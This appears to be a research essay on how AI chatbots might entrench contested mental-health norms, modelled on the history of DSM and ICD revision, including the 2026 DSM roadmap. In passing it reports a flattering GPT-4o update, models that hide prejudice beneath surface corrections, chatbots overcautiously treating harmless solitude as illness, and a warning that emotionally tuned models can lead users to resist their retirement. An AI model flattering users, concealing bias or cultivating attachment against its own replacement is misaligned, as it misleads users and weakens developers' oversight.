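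OpenAI's figures from October 2025 do not show how often ChatGPT makes this sort of mistake, because they include no separate results for bereaved, religious or autistic users. The company checked that the safety summaries it introduced later left ordinary conversations largely unchanged, and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. That is reassuring about the average user, but it could hide poor treatment of a small group. Common Sense Media, which tested Claude as teenagers might use it, praised its crisis resources but found that Claude could not reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer someone elsewhere.

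Developers acknowledge that much of this is unsettled. When Anthropic offered $5 million for independent research on users' wellbeing, it wrote that the industry was still working towards clear standards, for instance on what a model should do when a user seeks companionship. It asked applicants to test for excessive caution as well as harm. In September 2026 OpenAI released a benchmark it had developed with more than 80 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), earlier tests focused on emergencies and left out most of what people discuss, such as everyday stress or a difficult relationship.

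Extending the tests to everyday life makes sense because most conversations are about it, but people agree less there about what a good reply is. To find out whether a chatbot treats harmless differences as illness, researchers could give it pairs of messages that differ in one respect. In one message, a man who lives alone and talks mostly to a chatbot is content. In the other, he has stopped eating properly and missed his rent. A good chatbot would respond with concern to the second message, and a test should take off marks if it showed the same concern in response to the first.

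## How AI could fix a contested standard in place

If a chatbot shows concern for every contented recluse, its developer could correct that mistake within weeks. A locked-in mistake is harder to correct, because fewer people notice it or are listened to when they point it out. So far, there is little direct evidence that AI has locked in a norm about mental health. The argument that it could depends on studies of the separate steps and on two mathematical models of how opinions pass between people and AI systems.

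### Old norms in the training text

In 2019, governments approved ICD-11, which moved gender incongruence out of the chapter on mental disorders. Older books, news articles and forum posts still call it a disorder, and developers train language models on text like this. In *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) tested whether 16 models associated gender identities with illness. They gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "The person who is transgender has", and calculated how likely the model was to continue with each of 110 terms for physical and mental illnesses. They repeated this with "a man", "a woman", "nonbinary" and similar terms. Most of the models linked the transgender and nonbinary terms with mental illness.

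That does not prove that the models learned the link from old manuals. Many transgender people are distressed, partly because of how others treat them, so the models could also have learned it from sympathetic articles about that distress. Present-day prejudice is another possible source. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, found that both people and models expressed more negative stereotypes of these groups when answering survey questions. Hafner and her colleagues also tested sentence completion, which is very different from giving advice, and used models much weaker than current chatbots.

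Developers can train a model to stop expressing an association, but this may only hide it. Hafner and colleagues cite research in which such efforts reduced openly racist stereotypes but worsened prejudice against a dialect. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), models' covert prejudice against speakers of African American English exceeds any human stereotype researchers have measured experimentally. By analogy, a chatbot might say that being gay is not an illness and still be quicker to recommend therapy to a man who mentions his husband. A tester would have to send the chatbot the same message twice, once with a husband and once with a wife, because asking for its opinion would not reveal the difference.

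### One standard for very many people

A patient who gets a poor judgement from one psychiatrist can ask another. Disagreement between clinicians makes diagnosis less reliable, but it also keeps more than one standard in use. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and one company decides for all of them what counts as unhealthy reliance. A user who opens a new chat for a second opinion will probably get one based on the same standard.

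Models' responses also seem to vary less than people's preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a study of 15,000 people in five countries whose preferences varied much more than the responses of several language models. It also cites evidence that training on human ratings moves models towards the opinions of liberal, richer and better-educated people, and that these models reflect older and religious adults less well. Such models are a poor starting point for a standard about grief, since many widows are old and many religions have their own rules for mourning.

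However, companies' models do not all behave alike. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared how six models responded to users in distress, some of whom were also delusional. The models recognised distress equally well with and without delusions but differed in whether they acted on it, and there was a sharp divide between proprietary models and those with downloadable weights. Lin's depression ratings also varied widely between models, so two people with the same troubles may get different advice from two chatbots. Researchers can compare these differences, but they help users little if users cannot tell which standard they are getting.

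The companies' standards could become more alike because developers consult the same diagnostic manuals and may come to use the same tests, and because governments can impose one rule on all of them. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports that a Chinese regulation of 2026 prohibits companies from engineering emotional dependence, and that major platforms responded by removing companion features entirely. By this account, the platforms went further than the ban required. A cautious company has reason to do this, because removing a feature is safer than arguing with a regulator about where dependence begins.

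According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), how far AI makes people's behaviour more alike would depend on conditions such as the number of providers, the similarity of their models' outputs, the degree of personalisation and how readily people act on the advice. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a shared assistant can reduce the variety of people's language to a low level, while personalised assistants can preserve it. Personalisation is riskier for wellbeing than for prose style, because a chatbot that adapts to a man with delusions may end up agreeing with his delusions.

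### Opinions that return as evidence

Suppose users give high ratings to a chatbot when it urges a widow to see a therapist six months after her husband's death. The developer trains the next model on these ratings, and the new model gives the advice more often. More users come to regard six months as the normal limit for grief, so they rate the advice highly. The developer sees growing public agreement, although some of it came from the chatbot.

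*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop mathematically. In the model, one AI and N − 1 people all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person measures it repeatedly, with random error, and tells the AI their current estimate and how confident they are in it. The AI combines these reports and sends the result back to everyone. The people do not talk to one another.

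The symbol λ1 stands for how much the AI trusts each person, and λ2 for how much each person trusts the AI. A value of 0 means ignoring the other's estimate, and 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The fault in the system is that people treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, when it already contains their own earlier estimates. They therefore count the same evidence twice, report the result to the AI, and later count it again. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group will not settle on the true value if

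(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 > 1

In a group of 100 people and one AI, suppose both kinds of trust are 0.1. If each person starts with one unit of confidence, the AI gives each unit a weight of 0.1 and ends up with 10. Each person then gives those 10 units a weight of 0.1 and gets back exactly one. If both kinds of trust are 0.11, the unit comes back as 1.21, and after another round trip as 1.46. Confidence that grows in this way soon outweighs new measurements, so errors from the first few rounds become permanent. When Qiu and colleagues simulated the process, the group's estimate moved towards the truth when the product of the two trust values and the number of people was 0.9, but at 1.1 the group became confident in a false number every time.

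For a chatbot with a million users, λ1 times λ2 only has to exceed about one in a million to meet the condition. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger, which makes the condition harder to meet. If the developer averages its users' opinions, so that all of them together count as much as one person, λ1 in their formula is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ2 > 1, meaning that users would have to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. On this calculation, which Qiu and colleagues do not make, the danger depends less on how many users a chatbot has than on how its developer weighs their opinions.

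Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models that exchanged written opinions. They gave 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small model, opinions from an internet forum on four disputed topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority", which was the same model and had no information except what they had told it. The copies' opinions converged near one extreme on all four topics. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but 100 copies of one model are much more alike than 100 people, and no new evidence reached them during the discussion.

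The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT for a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on messages about morality, politics or religion. The variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. If the loop exists, the trend should turn downwards whenever the site switches to a newer version of a model. On the study's main measure it did so at all three switches, though one of these results was unclear on other measures. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

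Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not sure why the drops occurred. They also measured what people wrote about, not what they believed, so someone who stops asking a chatbot about religion may hold the same religious views as before.

AI-written medical records could create a similar loop. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on real clinical text, then trained each new generation only on the previous one's output. By the fourth generation, the vocabulary of the radiology reports had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample. Across the study, the rate at which models falsely reassured readers tripled to 40 per cent. The test was deliberately harsh, since hospitals will go on producing some real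 notes. The researchers also found that mixing in real data and filtering for quality preserved variety. Radiologists can check a report against the X-ray, but if software rewrites a widow's unusual way of mourning as a standard list of symptoms, a later reader may have no other record to check.

### Users held back by an old picture of themselves

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind modelled a different problem. Each user has a personal assistant that both learns and influences the user's values while society changes. They assume that at any moment some set of values would serve people best in current conditions, and they call this changing set the environment.

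At each step, the user moves part of the way towards the assistant's picture of their values and part of the way towards the environment. The fraction is α for the assistant and w for the environment. The assistant then updates its picture by moving a fraction λ of the way towards the user's actual values. It is always slightly out of date, so it pulls the user back towards what they used to think. If the environment moves at a steady speed v, the user ends up following it at a fixed distance:

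lag = (α + λ) / (λ × w) × v

The simulations' default settings were α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and a speed of 0.002 per step. Once everything moves at the same speed, the assistant's picture of the user must be 0.02 behind the user, because the assistant closes only a tenth of the gap at each step. It therefore pulls the user back by a tenth of 0.02, which is 0.002. To still move forward by 0.002, the user needs a pull of 0.004 from the environment, which is that strong only when the user is 0.08 behind it. Without the assistant's influence, the user would be 0.04 behind, so the assistant doubles the user's lag. An assistant that updated five times as fast would reduce that lag to 0.048.

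Users may not notice that their values are falling behind changes in the environment. In the model, they use the assistant more when it matches their values, whether or not those values suit the environment. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In one simulation of a large and sudden change, strongly influenced users stayed far from the new best values but kept using their assistants heavily.

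A written wellbeing standard differs from this assistant in an important way. It is the same for every user and changes only when the developer changes it. The model can be adapted to the extreme case, a standard that never updates. Put the old norm at 0 and suppose that the environment moves to 1 and stays there. A user at position V feels a pull of α × V back towards the old norm and a pull of w × (1 − V) towards the new one. They stop moving when the two are equal, which happens at

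V = w / (α + w)

With the default settings this is 0.05 / 0.15, or one third, so users only ever follow a third of the change. After a single lasting change, an assistant that keeps learning only delays users, because what it has learned eventually catches up with the change and it stops pulling them back.

Tomašev and colleagues treat a closely related case in an appendix, though they do not work out this one for a single change. They imagine two groups whose best values are +1 and −1, and a developer who gives every assistant the same fixed values at 0. If those values fully override what the assistants learn from users, and the groups do not influence each other, their formula gives the same fraction, so each group ends up a third of the way from the centre to its own best position. The distance between the groups shrinks from 2 to about 0.67, although the middle suits neither of them.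 For example, one community might mourn for forty days and another for years, and a chatbot with a single limit could draw both towards that limit.

The lag can also slow social change. In the equations of Tomašev and colleagues, if institutions adjust to the average user at the same rate as users learn, society changes at half the speed that outside conditions would otherwise produce, and at a third of that speed once the assistants exert their pull. This could affect diagnostic manuals, since the DSM's rule on prolonged grief depends on what a culture expects of mourners. If chatbots kept those expectations in place, a committee that consulted the expectations would find support for the existing rule.

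### What the models assume

Both models work only if there is a right answer. Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as confidence in a false belief, and Tomašev and colleagues measure how far users are from the best values. That may suit a question such as whether a drug prevents relapse, but there may be no correct answer to how much company a good life needs. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to argue that values such as liberty and mercy have no common scale, so there may be no correct way to weigh them against each other. If he is right, nobody can say how far a user is from the best values, because there is no agreed point to measure from.

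Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats every change in the environment as one that people should follow, and that attachment to older values could protect people when, for instance, support for human rights is declining. A Soviet citizen who adapted well to official opinion in 1970 would have learned to regard dissidents as mentally ill, and an assistant that hindered this adaptation would have done some good.

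Some of the results do not depend on the question having a right answer. In the first model, people become more certain without learning anything new, which is a fault whatever their opinion. In the second, a fixed standard makes groups more alike and resists change in every direction. Both effects would make a contested norm harder to question, even if nobody could prove it wrong.

The numbers are much less certain. Nobody has measured how strongly a chatbot affects people's ideas about healthy grief, and a step in the simulations could stand for a day or a year. If w were 0.2 and α were 0.01, users would follow 95 per cent of a lasting change even if the standard never updated. Neither model was designed for diagnosis, and both leave out much of ordinary life. In the first model people cannot talk to one another, and in the second everyone has an AI assistant.

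Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that an AI system may change the values by which people later judge it, which he calls "performative target shift". This is a problem for a developer who asks users what they think to avoid choosing the right answer itself. If a chatbot has told people for five years that six months is long enough to grieve, a survey that finds most people agree is weak evidence for the limit. The effect would be strongest on people who talk to hardly anyone else about their troubles. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that when a chatbot is the main place where someone works through distress, what it tells them shapes how they understand themselves. Hacking described something similar in patients who learned from their therapists how to have multiple personalities.

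### Complaints treated as symptoms

Even a strong norm can change if the people it harms can object. But others can use a norm about mental health to discredit those people, as Soviet psychiatrists did with dissidents. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that institutions do something similar to people who form attachments to chatbots, treating what these users report as evidence of their confusion and so "converting testimony into symptom". Any further protest then seems to confirm the diagnosis.

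Their main example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many users found unusually warm. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it within days after protests under the hashtag #keep4o, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Bye and Kuhlmann cite an estimate that the retirement affected 800,000 users, and say that critics dismissed their complaints as dangerous dependency. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) gives some support to their account of the critics. It suggests that research on companion chatbots gives grounds for reading the protest as grief caused by attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". It also reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. To its credit, the paper set out to test users' claims about what had changed.

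The protesters' posts expressed more than grief. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts and found 22,879 that gave an explicit reason for keeping the model or objecting to OpenAI's actions. Of these, about 37 per cent cited trust or a relationship with GPT-4o, 29 per cent cited users' rights or fair treatment, and 25 per cent cited wider social values. A post could count under two headings. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days and found a similar mix. Some people had built the model into their work, others regarded it as a companion, and many objected to losing the choice. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

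These posts cannot show what most users thought. Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's from 6,270 that averaged about ten posts each. Wu also sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, and gives only preliminary figures for how reliably it sorted them.

Bye and Kuhlmann are right that a user's attachment to a chatbot does not refute their argument. Someone who has never used GPT-4o could also think that two weeks' notice of its retirement was too short, and the argument is no weaker when a user in tears makes it. They are less convincing when they stress that users often know what a chatbot is, since gamblers know what a slot machine is and some still need help. Users' accounts of their own lives are good evidence of what they value and how they feel, but weaker evidence of whether a habit is harming them. Bye and Kuhlmann accept that some chatbots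 have done serious harm, but they object to presuming that every attached user is mistaken.

This presumption could also become part of the software. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is happy with few friends and finds its advice patronising. A detector trained to look for exclusive attachment might count his complaint as another warning sign. If the developer then left flagged users' ratings out of its training data, his objection would never affect the chatbot's training. There is no public evidence that any developer does this. Outsiders could not easily check, though, because OpenAI has not published the full definitions it uses.

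Developers also cannot simply give users whatever they approve of, because Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations got more approval than usual. It is hard to discount some ratings without also discounting those of the contented recluse, who may be right.

### Revision in weeks instead of decades

These worries matter less if developers can correct a bad standard quickly, and there is good evidence that they can. The APA took forty years to remove the last trace of the homosexuality diagnosis from the DSM, but OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to emotional reliance in about two months. Anthropic has corrected some of its models' responses just by editing a system prompt. A standard that changes every few weeks is very different from one that never changes, and in the second model, faster updates reduce the lag.

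Some parts of a standard may be slower to change than others. A developer can rewrite an instruction in an afternoon, but the model may keep associations it learned from its training text. Any schools or insurers that have adopted the old standard will also have to change their forms and contracts, as they do when the DSM changes.

The larger problem is that speed helps whoever controls the standard, whatever their aims. The formula for a fixed standard also applies in reverse, when the environment stays still and the developer moves its standard. Users then follow α / (α + w) of the move, which is two thirds with the default settings, and they cover more than half of that distance within five steps. This is true whether the new standard is better or worse.

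OpenAI's record with GPT-4o includes both kinds of change. In April 2025 it released an update that made the model flatter people too much, and soon withdrew it. The correction was fairly easy because hardly anyone defends flattery. A new rule about how much solitude is healthy would have defenders, and many users might never notice it. In September 2025 OpenAI began moving some sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. This may well have protected some people in danger, but the company also decided for all its users which conversations needed more caution.

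The APA's slower procedure had an advantage here, since members who disliked the 1973 decision could force a vote on it. GPT-4o's users had about two weeks' notice of its retirement. They had won a reversal in August by protesting, but OpenAI was not obliged to listen again.

Governments can also use AI to impose a contested standard quickly. Soviet psychiatry had to train doctors over many years to spread the diagnosis of sluggish schizophrenia, and some of them resisted. A government that wanted chatbots to treat political anger as a sign of illness would need to pressure only a few companies. The Chinese rule on emotional dependence has a much more defensible aim, but the platforms' response to it shows how quickly companies can withdraw a service from millions of people when a state objects.

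Spizzirri argues that writing values down becomes a trap when the specification "ceases to update from the process it governs". Frequent revision alone does not prevent this. A company could rewrite its wellbeing standard every month on its lawyers' advice, and the standard would still meet that description if nothing that happened to users affected the changes.

Replacing AI models quickly can also deprive critics of the evidence they need. Anyone can still buy a copy of DSM-II and read what it called a disorder. According to Wu, OpenAI removed the later version of GPT-4o from its service for software developers in February 2026 and, as of August, had not provided a fixed copy of it. The most recent fixed copy of GPT-4o available dated from November 2024. Researchers could therefore no longer run the later version to check the protesters' claims about how it had treated them.

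## How psychiatry now revises its manuals

In 1972 Ronald Gold found out who was responsible for the DSM only because he had interrupted a conference that Robert Spitzer was attending. Today outsiders can submit a form on the APA's website. Since the disputes of the 1970s and 1980s, the APA and the WHO have both begun to publish drafts, invite comments and test new criteria on patients. Outsiders can now get a hearing without disrupting a conference, but they still find it hard to change a diagnosis, and especially hard to remove one.

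### Thirteen thousand comments on DSM-5

To write DSM-5, the APA set up a work group of specialists for each family of disorders. It posted a first draft online in February 2010 and two more later. Clinicians, researchers, patients and families sent more than 13,000 comments, according to an APA statement in Dx Revision Watch's *American Psychiatric Association Board of Trustees approves final DSM-5 diagnostic criteria*.

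The APA also appointed two panels to check the work groups' proposals. According to MDedge, a Scientific Review Committee set up in 2010 judged the strength of the evidence, and a second committee set up in 2011 judged each change's usefulness to clinicians and likely effect on public health. This was an improvement on 1973, when the research council approved Spitzer's proposal mainly because its custom was to accept expert groups' recommendations. But the second committee started only after the first draft was public, when the work groups already had positions to defend.

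It is hard to tell what the comments changed. The APA said that the groups considered every comment and made revisions "where warranted", which could mean many revisions or very few. The autism group received the most comments and still went ahead with the merger, but with a note to protect people who already had a diagnosis. Critics who wanted to keep the bereavement exclusion also got a note in the manual instead.

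In 2012 the APA did back down on two proposed diagnoses that critics had attacked. It moved "attenuated psychosis syndrome", for people with mild symptoms that might develop into psychosis, to the section for further study, and it dropped mixed anxiety-depressive disorder. In the field trials, clinicians had seen too few patients to test the first properly, and they had agreed about the second no more often than chance would predict. The comments and the data both gave the APA reason to back down, so nobody can say which persuaded it. In the autism dispute, the work group read the data as contradicting the comments, and it followed the data.

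That was not necessarily wrong. People who comment on a draft are not a representative sample of the people it affects, and the number of comments depends partly on which groups have mailing lists. A good argument may also come from only one person. The APA could have made the comment process more useful by publishing the main objections to each proposal with the work group's answers.

### A proposal form open to anyone

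Nineteen years passed between DSM-IV and DSM-5. Psychiatric News (2018) described this way of revising the manual as slow and costly, and said that it encouraged new categories and relied too heavily on expert opinion. Such long gaps would encourage new categories because specialists who get one chance in two decades to add a diagnosis have good reason to take it.

In December 2016 the American Psychiatric Association (APA) opened a website where anyone can propose changes to the DSM at any time. Psychiatric News (2017) reported that Paul Appelbaum, who chaired the committee in charge, wanted clinicians, researchers and the public to help make the manual a "living document". According to the APA's *Submit Proposals for Making Changes to DSM-5-TR*, the proposer of most changes must supply reasons, data showing that the change would make the diagnosis more valid, evidence that clinicians could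 apply it reliably and find it useful, and an account of the harm it might do. Corrections of unclear wording need no data. A Steering Committee of experts decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If it is, the APA posts the proposal for public comment. The committee then sends its recommendation and a summary of the comments to the Board of Trustees, which makes the final decision.

Prolonged grief disorder was the first new diagnosis to pass through this system. Its supporters submitted a proposal in 2018, and a workshop in New York in June 2019 worked towards agreed criteria. According to Psychiatric News' *Board Approves New Prolonged Grief Disorder for DSM*, the Steering Committee approved the criteria in January 2020, posted them for comment that spring and approved them again in August, after which they went to the trustees. The decision took about two years, and the diagnosis appeared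 in the manual in 2022.

Few other proposals got so far. The committee received 29 between November 2017 and November 2020. By then the APA had added prolonged grief disorder, changed the criteria for one eating disorder, revised the text on schizophrenia and intellectual disability, and added codes for suicidal behaviour and self-injury, which it does not class as disorders. The trustees rejected one change to the text. The committee had sent back 17 proposals with a request for more data, and nobody had yet resubmitted any.

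This record suggests that the committee takes its evidence rules seriously, which should reassure anyone who worries that campaigning alone could get a diagnosis into the manual. The rules also favour people with research behind them, so although anyone can propose a change, in practice it usually takes a researcher to get it adopted. Holly Prigerson and her colleagues could draw on decades of follow-up studies and several trials of therapy. A group of patients who think a diagnosis harms them will seldom have comparable evidence.

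The system works best for small corrections. In 2026 a clinician asked whether autism severity should have one rating or two, because the manual was unclear. The committee proposed new wording that would have clinicians rate difficulties with social communication separately from repetitive behaviour. The public could comment until 30 April, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM-5-TR)* page. Under the old system, the clinician might have waited years for an answer.

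The separate entry for postpartum psychosis that Mirhom wants would be a harder test. Clinicians can already record that a mood disorder or brief psychosis began during pregnancy or within four weeks of birth. A proposer would need data showing that a new category does better than that label, not just that the illness is real and serious.

### Why removal is harder than addition

None of the changes from those 29 proposals removed a diagnosis. This could be chance, since the APA does accept proposals for deletion and three years is a short time. But there are reasons to expect it. Whoever wants a diagnosis removed has to produce the evidence, while the diagnosis itself may have entered the manual decades ago on much weaker evidence. Companies and universities also have little reason to fund research whose main result would be to remove a category.

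Full revisions at least forced someone to look at every entry. For DSM-5, the APA merged Asperger's disorder into autism and removed Rett syndrome, a rare condition that causes severe disability, after researchers had found its genetic basis. When changes depend on proposals, an entry that nobody complains about can stay indefinitely. The ICD's counterpart to ego-dystonic homosexuality, "egodystonic sexual orientation", stayed for years with almost no sign that anyone used it, and a scheduled revision led the WHO to check.

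Removal can also hurt patients. After Rett syndrome left the DSM, some American insurers stopped paying to treat its psychiatric symptoms. The APA committee planning the next manual acknowledged this in *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM* (Oquendo and colleagues, 2026). The APA is right to ask people who propose changes whether those changes could cause harm, but it would be fairer to ask the same about leaving a diagnosis in the manual.

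If Charles Silverstein had used today's form in 1973, he would not have needed Gold's chance meeting, and he could have attached the studies by Hooker and Siegelman. But his case also depended on a judgement about what psychiatry is for, and the form, which requires data on validity and reliability, has no obvious place for one. A cautious committee could have sent the proposal back for more data.

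The public would probably not have known, because the APA posts only those proposals that its committee considers well enough supported. Outsiders cannot read the others or judge whether the committee was right to return them. Proposers must also accept a *Confidentiality and Copyright Agreement Disclosure form*, which states that the changes they suggest have not been published before. Read literally, this would prevent campaigners from submitting criteria they had already argued for in print. The trustees see a summary of the public comments, but critics of a decision have no routine way to force another look at it, as Socarides and Bieber did with their referendum in 1974.

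Gradual revision also depends on researchers continuing to use the same methods to judge validity, as Kendler and First point out in *Alternative futures for the DSM revision process*. If genetics or brain imaging changed those methods, psychiatrists might do better to start again than to keep improving the old categories one at a time.

### How the WHO tested ICD-11

The WHO had to write a manual for clinicians in very different health systems, so it tested its drafts in many countries. In online studies, clinicians read descriptions of invented patients and made diagnoses using either the ICD-10 guidelines or the proposed ones. Because both groups read the same cases, the researchers could see whether the new wording changed the diagnoses. The APA had considered this kind of side-by-side comparison too cumbersome for DSM-5.

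The WHO then arranged studies with real patients at clinics in 13 countries. Agreement was moderate to very high, but the two clinicians sat in on the same interview, which makes agreement easier than in the DSM-5 trials. Neither kind of study could show whether a category belonged in the manual, but other research for ICD-11 came closer. Cochran and colleagues looked for any sign that clinicians used the old sexual orientation categories, and Robles and colleagues tested whether transgender people's distress came from their identity or from how others treated them. The WHO made a large change in both cases.

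The WHO also ran an open online platform while drafting ICD-11, and has kept it for later updates. People who register can propose changes, comment on other people's proposals and read the discussion, so an objection stays visible even if the WHO rejects it. Governments must approve each new edition. Their approval gives ICD-11 a kind of public authority that a professional association cannot claim, though health ministers are unlikely to have studied the criteria for individual disorders.

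| | DSM-5 revision | DSM proposals since 2016 | ICD-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a change | Work groups | Anyone | WHO working groups; anyone registered on the platform |
| Who decides | APA trustees | APA trustees, if the Steering Committee recommends it | WHO; governments approve new editions |
| Evidence | Literature reviews; field trials for some diagnoses | Data on validity, reliability, usefulness and harm | Literature reviews; international field studies |
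| Where objections go | Comments to the work groups | Comments on posted proposals, summarised for the trustees | Public discussion on the platform |
| Removals | Rett syndrome; Asperger's merged into autism | None by November 2020 | Sexual orientation categories |

A correction to the ICD helps patients only after their country adopts it. Oquendo and colleagues note that the United States still uses a version of ICD-10 for billing.

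The two manuals have also become more alike, partly on purpose. Regier, Kuhl and Kupfer (2013), in *The DSM-5*, wrote that much of the decision-making was driven by a wish to match the coming ICD-11. Similar manuals are convenient for researchers and for anyone who moves between countries. But if one committee copies another, their agreement is not independent evidence that either is right. The manuals' different time thresholds for prolonged grief are awkward for clinicians, but they make it easier to see that people chose those thresholds.

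### The roadmap of January 2026

In 2024 the American Psychiatric Association (APA) set up a committee, chaired by the University of Pennsylvania psychiatrist Maria Oquendo, to plan the next DSM. The association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) summarises the five papers the committee published in January 2026. The committee proposes that an assessment have four parts: the person's circumstances, biological factors, diagnoses, and symptoms such as anxiety that occur across many disorders.

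One of the papers describes a hypothetical patient with prolonged grief disorder, PTSD and an alcohol problem. Under the present manual, a clinician could record only those three diagnoses. Under the new one, the clinician would also record the patient's low income, risk of losing a job, childhood physical abuse, irritable bowel syndrome, an overactive amygdala on a brain scan, and anxiety that does not amount to a separate disorder. If the clinician knew less, a broad diagnosis such as "psychosis" or "trauma-related disorder" would be enough.

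The biological part would be nearly empty at first, because the committee's experts found almost no markers accurate enough for routine use. In Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026), the psychiatrist Awais Aftab quotes figures showing that people in the top tenth of genetic risk for schizophrenia have 2.3 times the odds of a diagnosis. Schizophrenia is uncommon, so most of them will still never develop it.

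The proposal on functioning and quality of life matters more for contested norms. Functioning means what a person can do, such as hold a job or maintain relationships. Quality of life also includes how satisfied the person is. The committee wants clinicians to assess both as part of every diagnosis. Earlier editions used a single scale, on which a patient could get the same score for serious symptoms or for serious impairment. DSM-5 put the replacement for that scale in a section that many readers took to be optional.

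Asking patients how satisfied they are would put their own standards in the record. A psychiatrist who routinely asked this in the 1960s might have recorded that some gay patients were content with their lives. Scores for functioning are less neutral. If maintaining relationships counts as functioning, a contented recluse will score badly, and the clinician will have to decide which of the two measures to believe. In practice, even the short questionnaires the committee considered, with 12 and 16 items, may take too long for a busy clinic.

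The committee also wants the next DSM to be an online "living document", probably updated every year. The American Psychiatric Association had used the same phrase in 2017, but Nitin Gogtay, one of the committee's vice chairs, admitted on the association's *Mental Health Pathfinders* podcast that the idea had not caught on with DSM-5. He told reporters in January that this was partly because many clinicians kept using the printed book, which no longer matched the digital version (Psychiatric Times' *A New and Improved DSM?* (2026)). Annual updates could make this mismatch worse unless clinicians, insurers and courts all switch at once. Gogtay said the committee still has to work out how often it can make changes without too much disruption.

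The new title would be *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*. The committee wanted a new name because the DSM no longer exists to gather hospital statistics, and it chose one that keeps the initials. It presented the name as a proposal in January, but by May *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reported that the APA "will" rename the manual, the firmest decision since the roadmap came out. The APA gave no publication date in January. In June the other vice chair, Jonathan Alpert, told Psychiatric Times (2026) that the work ahead included adding new disorders and refining existing ones. The committee for DSM-5-TR is still considering proposals.

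### What the critics want

Eduard Vieta, a Barcelona psychiatrist who advised on DSM-5, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The roadmap for the new DSM, the ‘bible’ of psychiatry, unveiled* (2026) that the roadmap's direction was right. He recognised many of its ideas from the DSM-5 discussions of 2007 and 2008, but DSM-5 had left them out or adopted them only in part. Natalia Martín-María, a psychologist in Madrid, worried in the same article that too much weight on biology would become a new way of making ordinary distress look medical.

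The most common complaint is about validity. Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (2026) argues that the committee has largely overlooked whether the diagnoses are real. That is a little unfair, because Oquendo and colleagues discuss the criticism and accept it. They answer that nobody has offered a ready-to-use solution, and that clinicians need some manual in the meantime. In the podcast, Oquendo added that medicine needs categories because a doctor has to decide whether to treat someone.

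Her point explains why a manual needs cut-offs, but not why they should be where they are. Aftab compares them with the cut-offs for high blood pressure, which doctors set to manage the risk of heart disease. He finds no such purpose behind many of the DSM's cut-offs. Spitzer reportedly said that he required five symptoms for depression because four seemed too few and six too many. Aftab does not object to best guesses, but he wants the manual to identify which cut-offs are guesses and give the evidence for the rest. He also wants it to show how well supported each diagnosis is, because schizophrenia and a little-studied childhood disorder now appear equally well established.

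These are probably the most useful suggestions made about the roadmap, and among the easiest to carry out. The committee could print its reasons for a threshold without first settling what a disorder is. If the entry for prolonged grief explained how the APA chose one year as the minimum, a clinician whose patient was suffering ten months after a death would know how seriously to take the limit. A later committee could also see which reasons no longer held.

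Aftab has two larger objections. He calls it "an inexcusable oversight" that the four parts leave no place for psychological traits, such as how a person forms attachments. He also objects that the manual still defines a disorder by a "dysfunction" that it never explains. He thinks the criteria rely on everyday expectations of how people should be. The APA could say so openly, or it could drop the word "dysfunction" and describe the manual as a guide to states that bring people to a clinic and need care. That change would make it clearer that a diagnosis does not prove that something inside the person has broken.

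Veldmeijer, Batstra and Van Os (2026) go further in *The DSM needs more than revision*. They cite estimates that systems based on the DSM classify about a quarter of people in rich countries as having a disorder each year. They complain that the committee treats such numbers as a sign of more illness in individuals, when the cause might be worse living conditions or categories that have grown too broad. They would keep only broad groups, such as depression or psychosis, for insurance and statistics, and have clinicians and patients work out the rest together. They would keep these groups because they acknowledge that care would be hard to standardise if it relied on dialogue alone. Their plan could still bring back some of the disagreement that DSM-III was meant to fix, though less would depend on the exact label.

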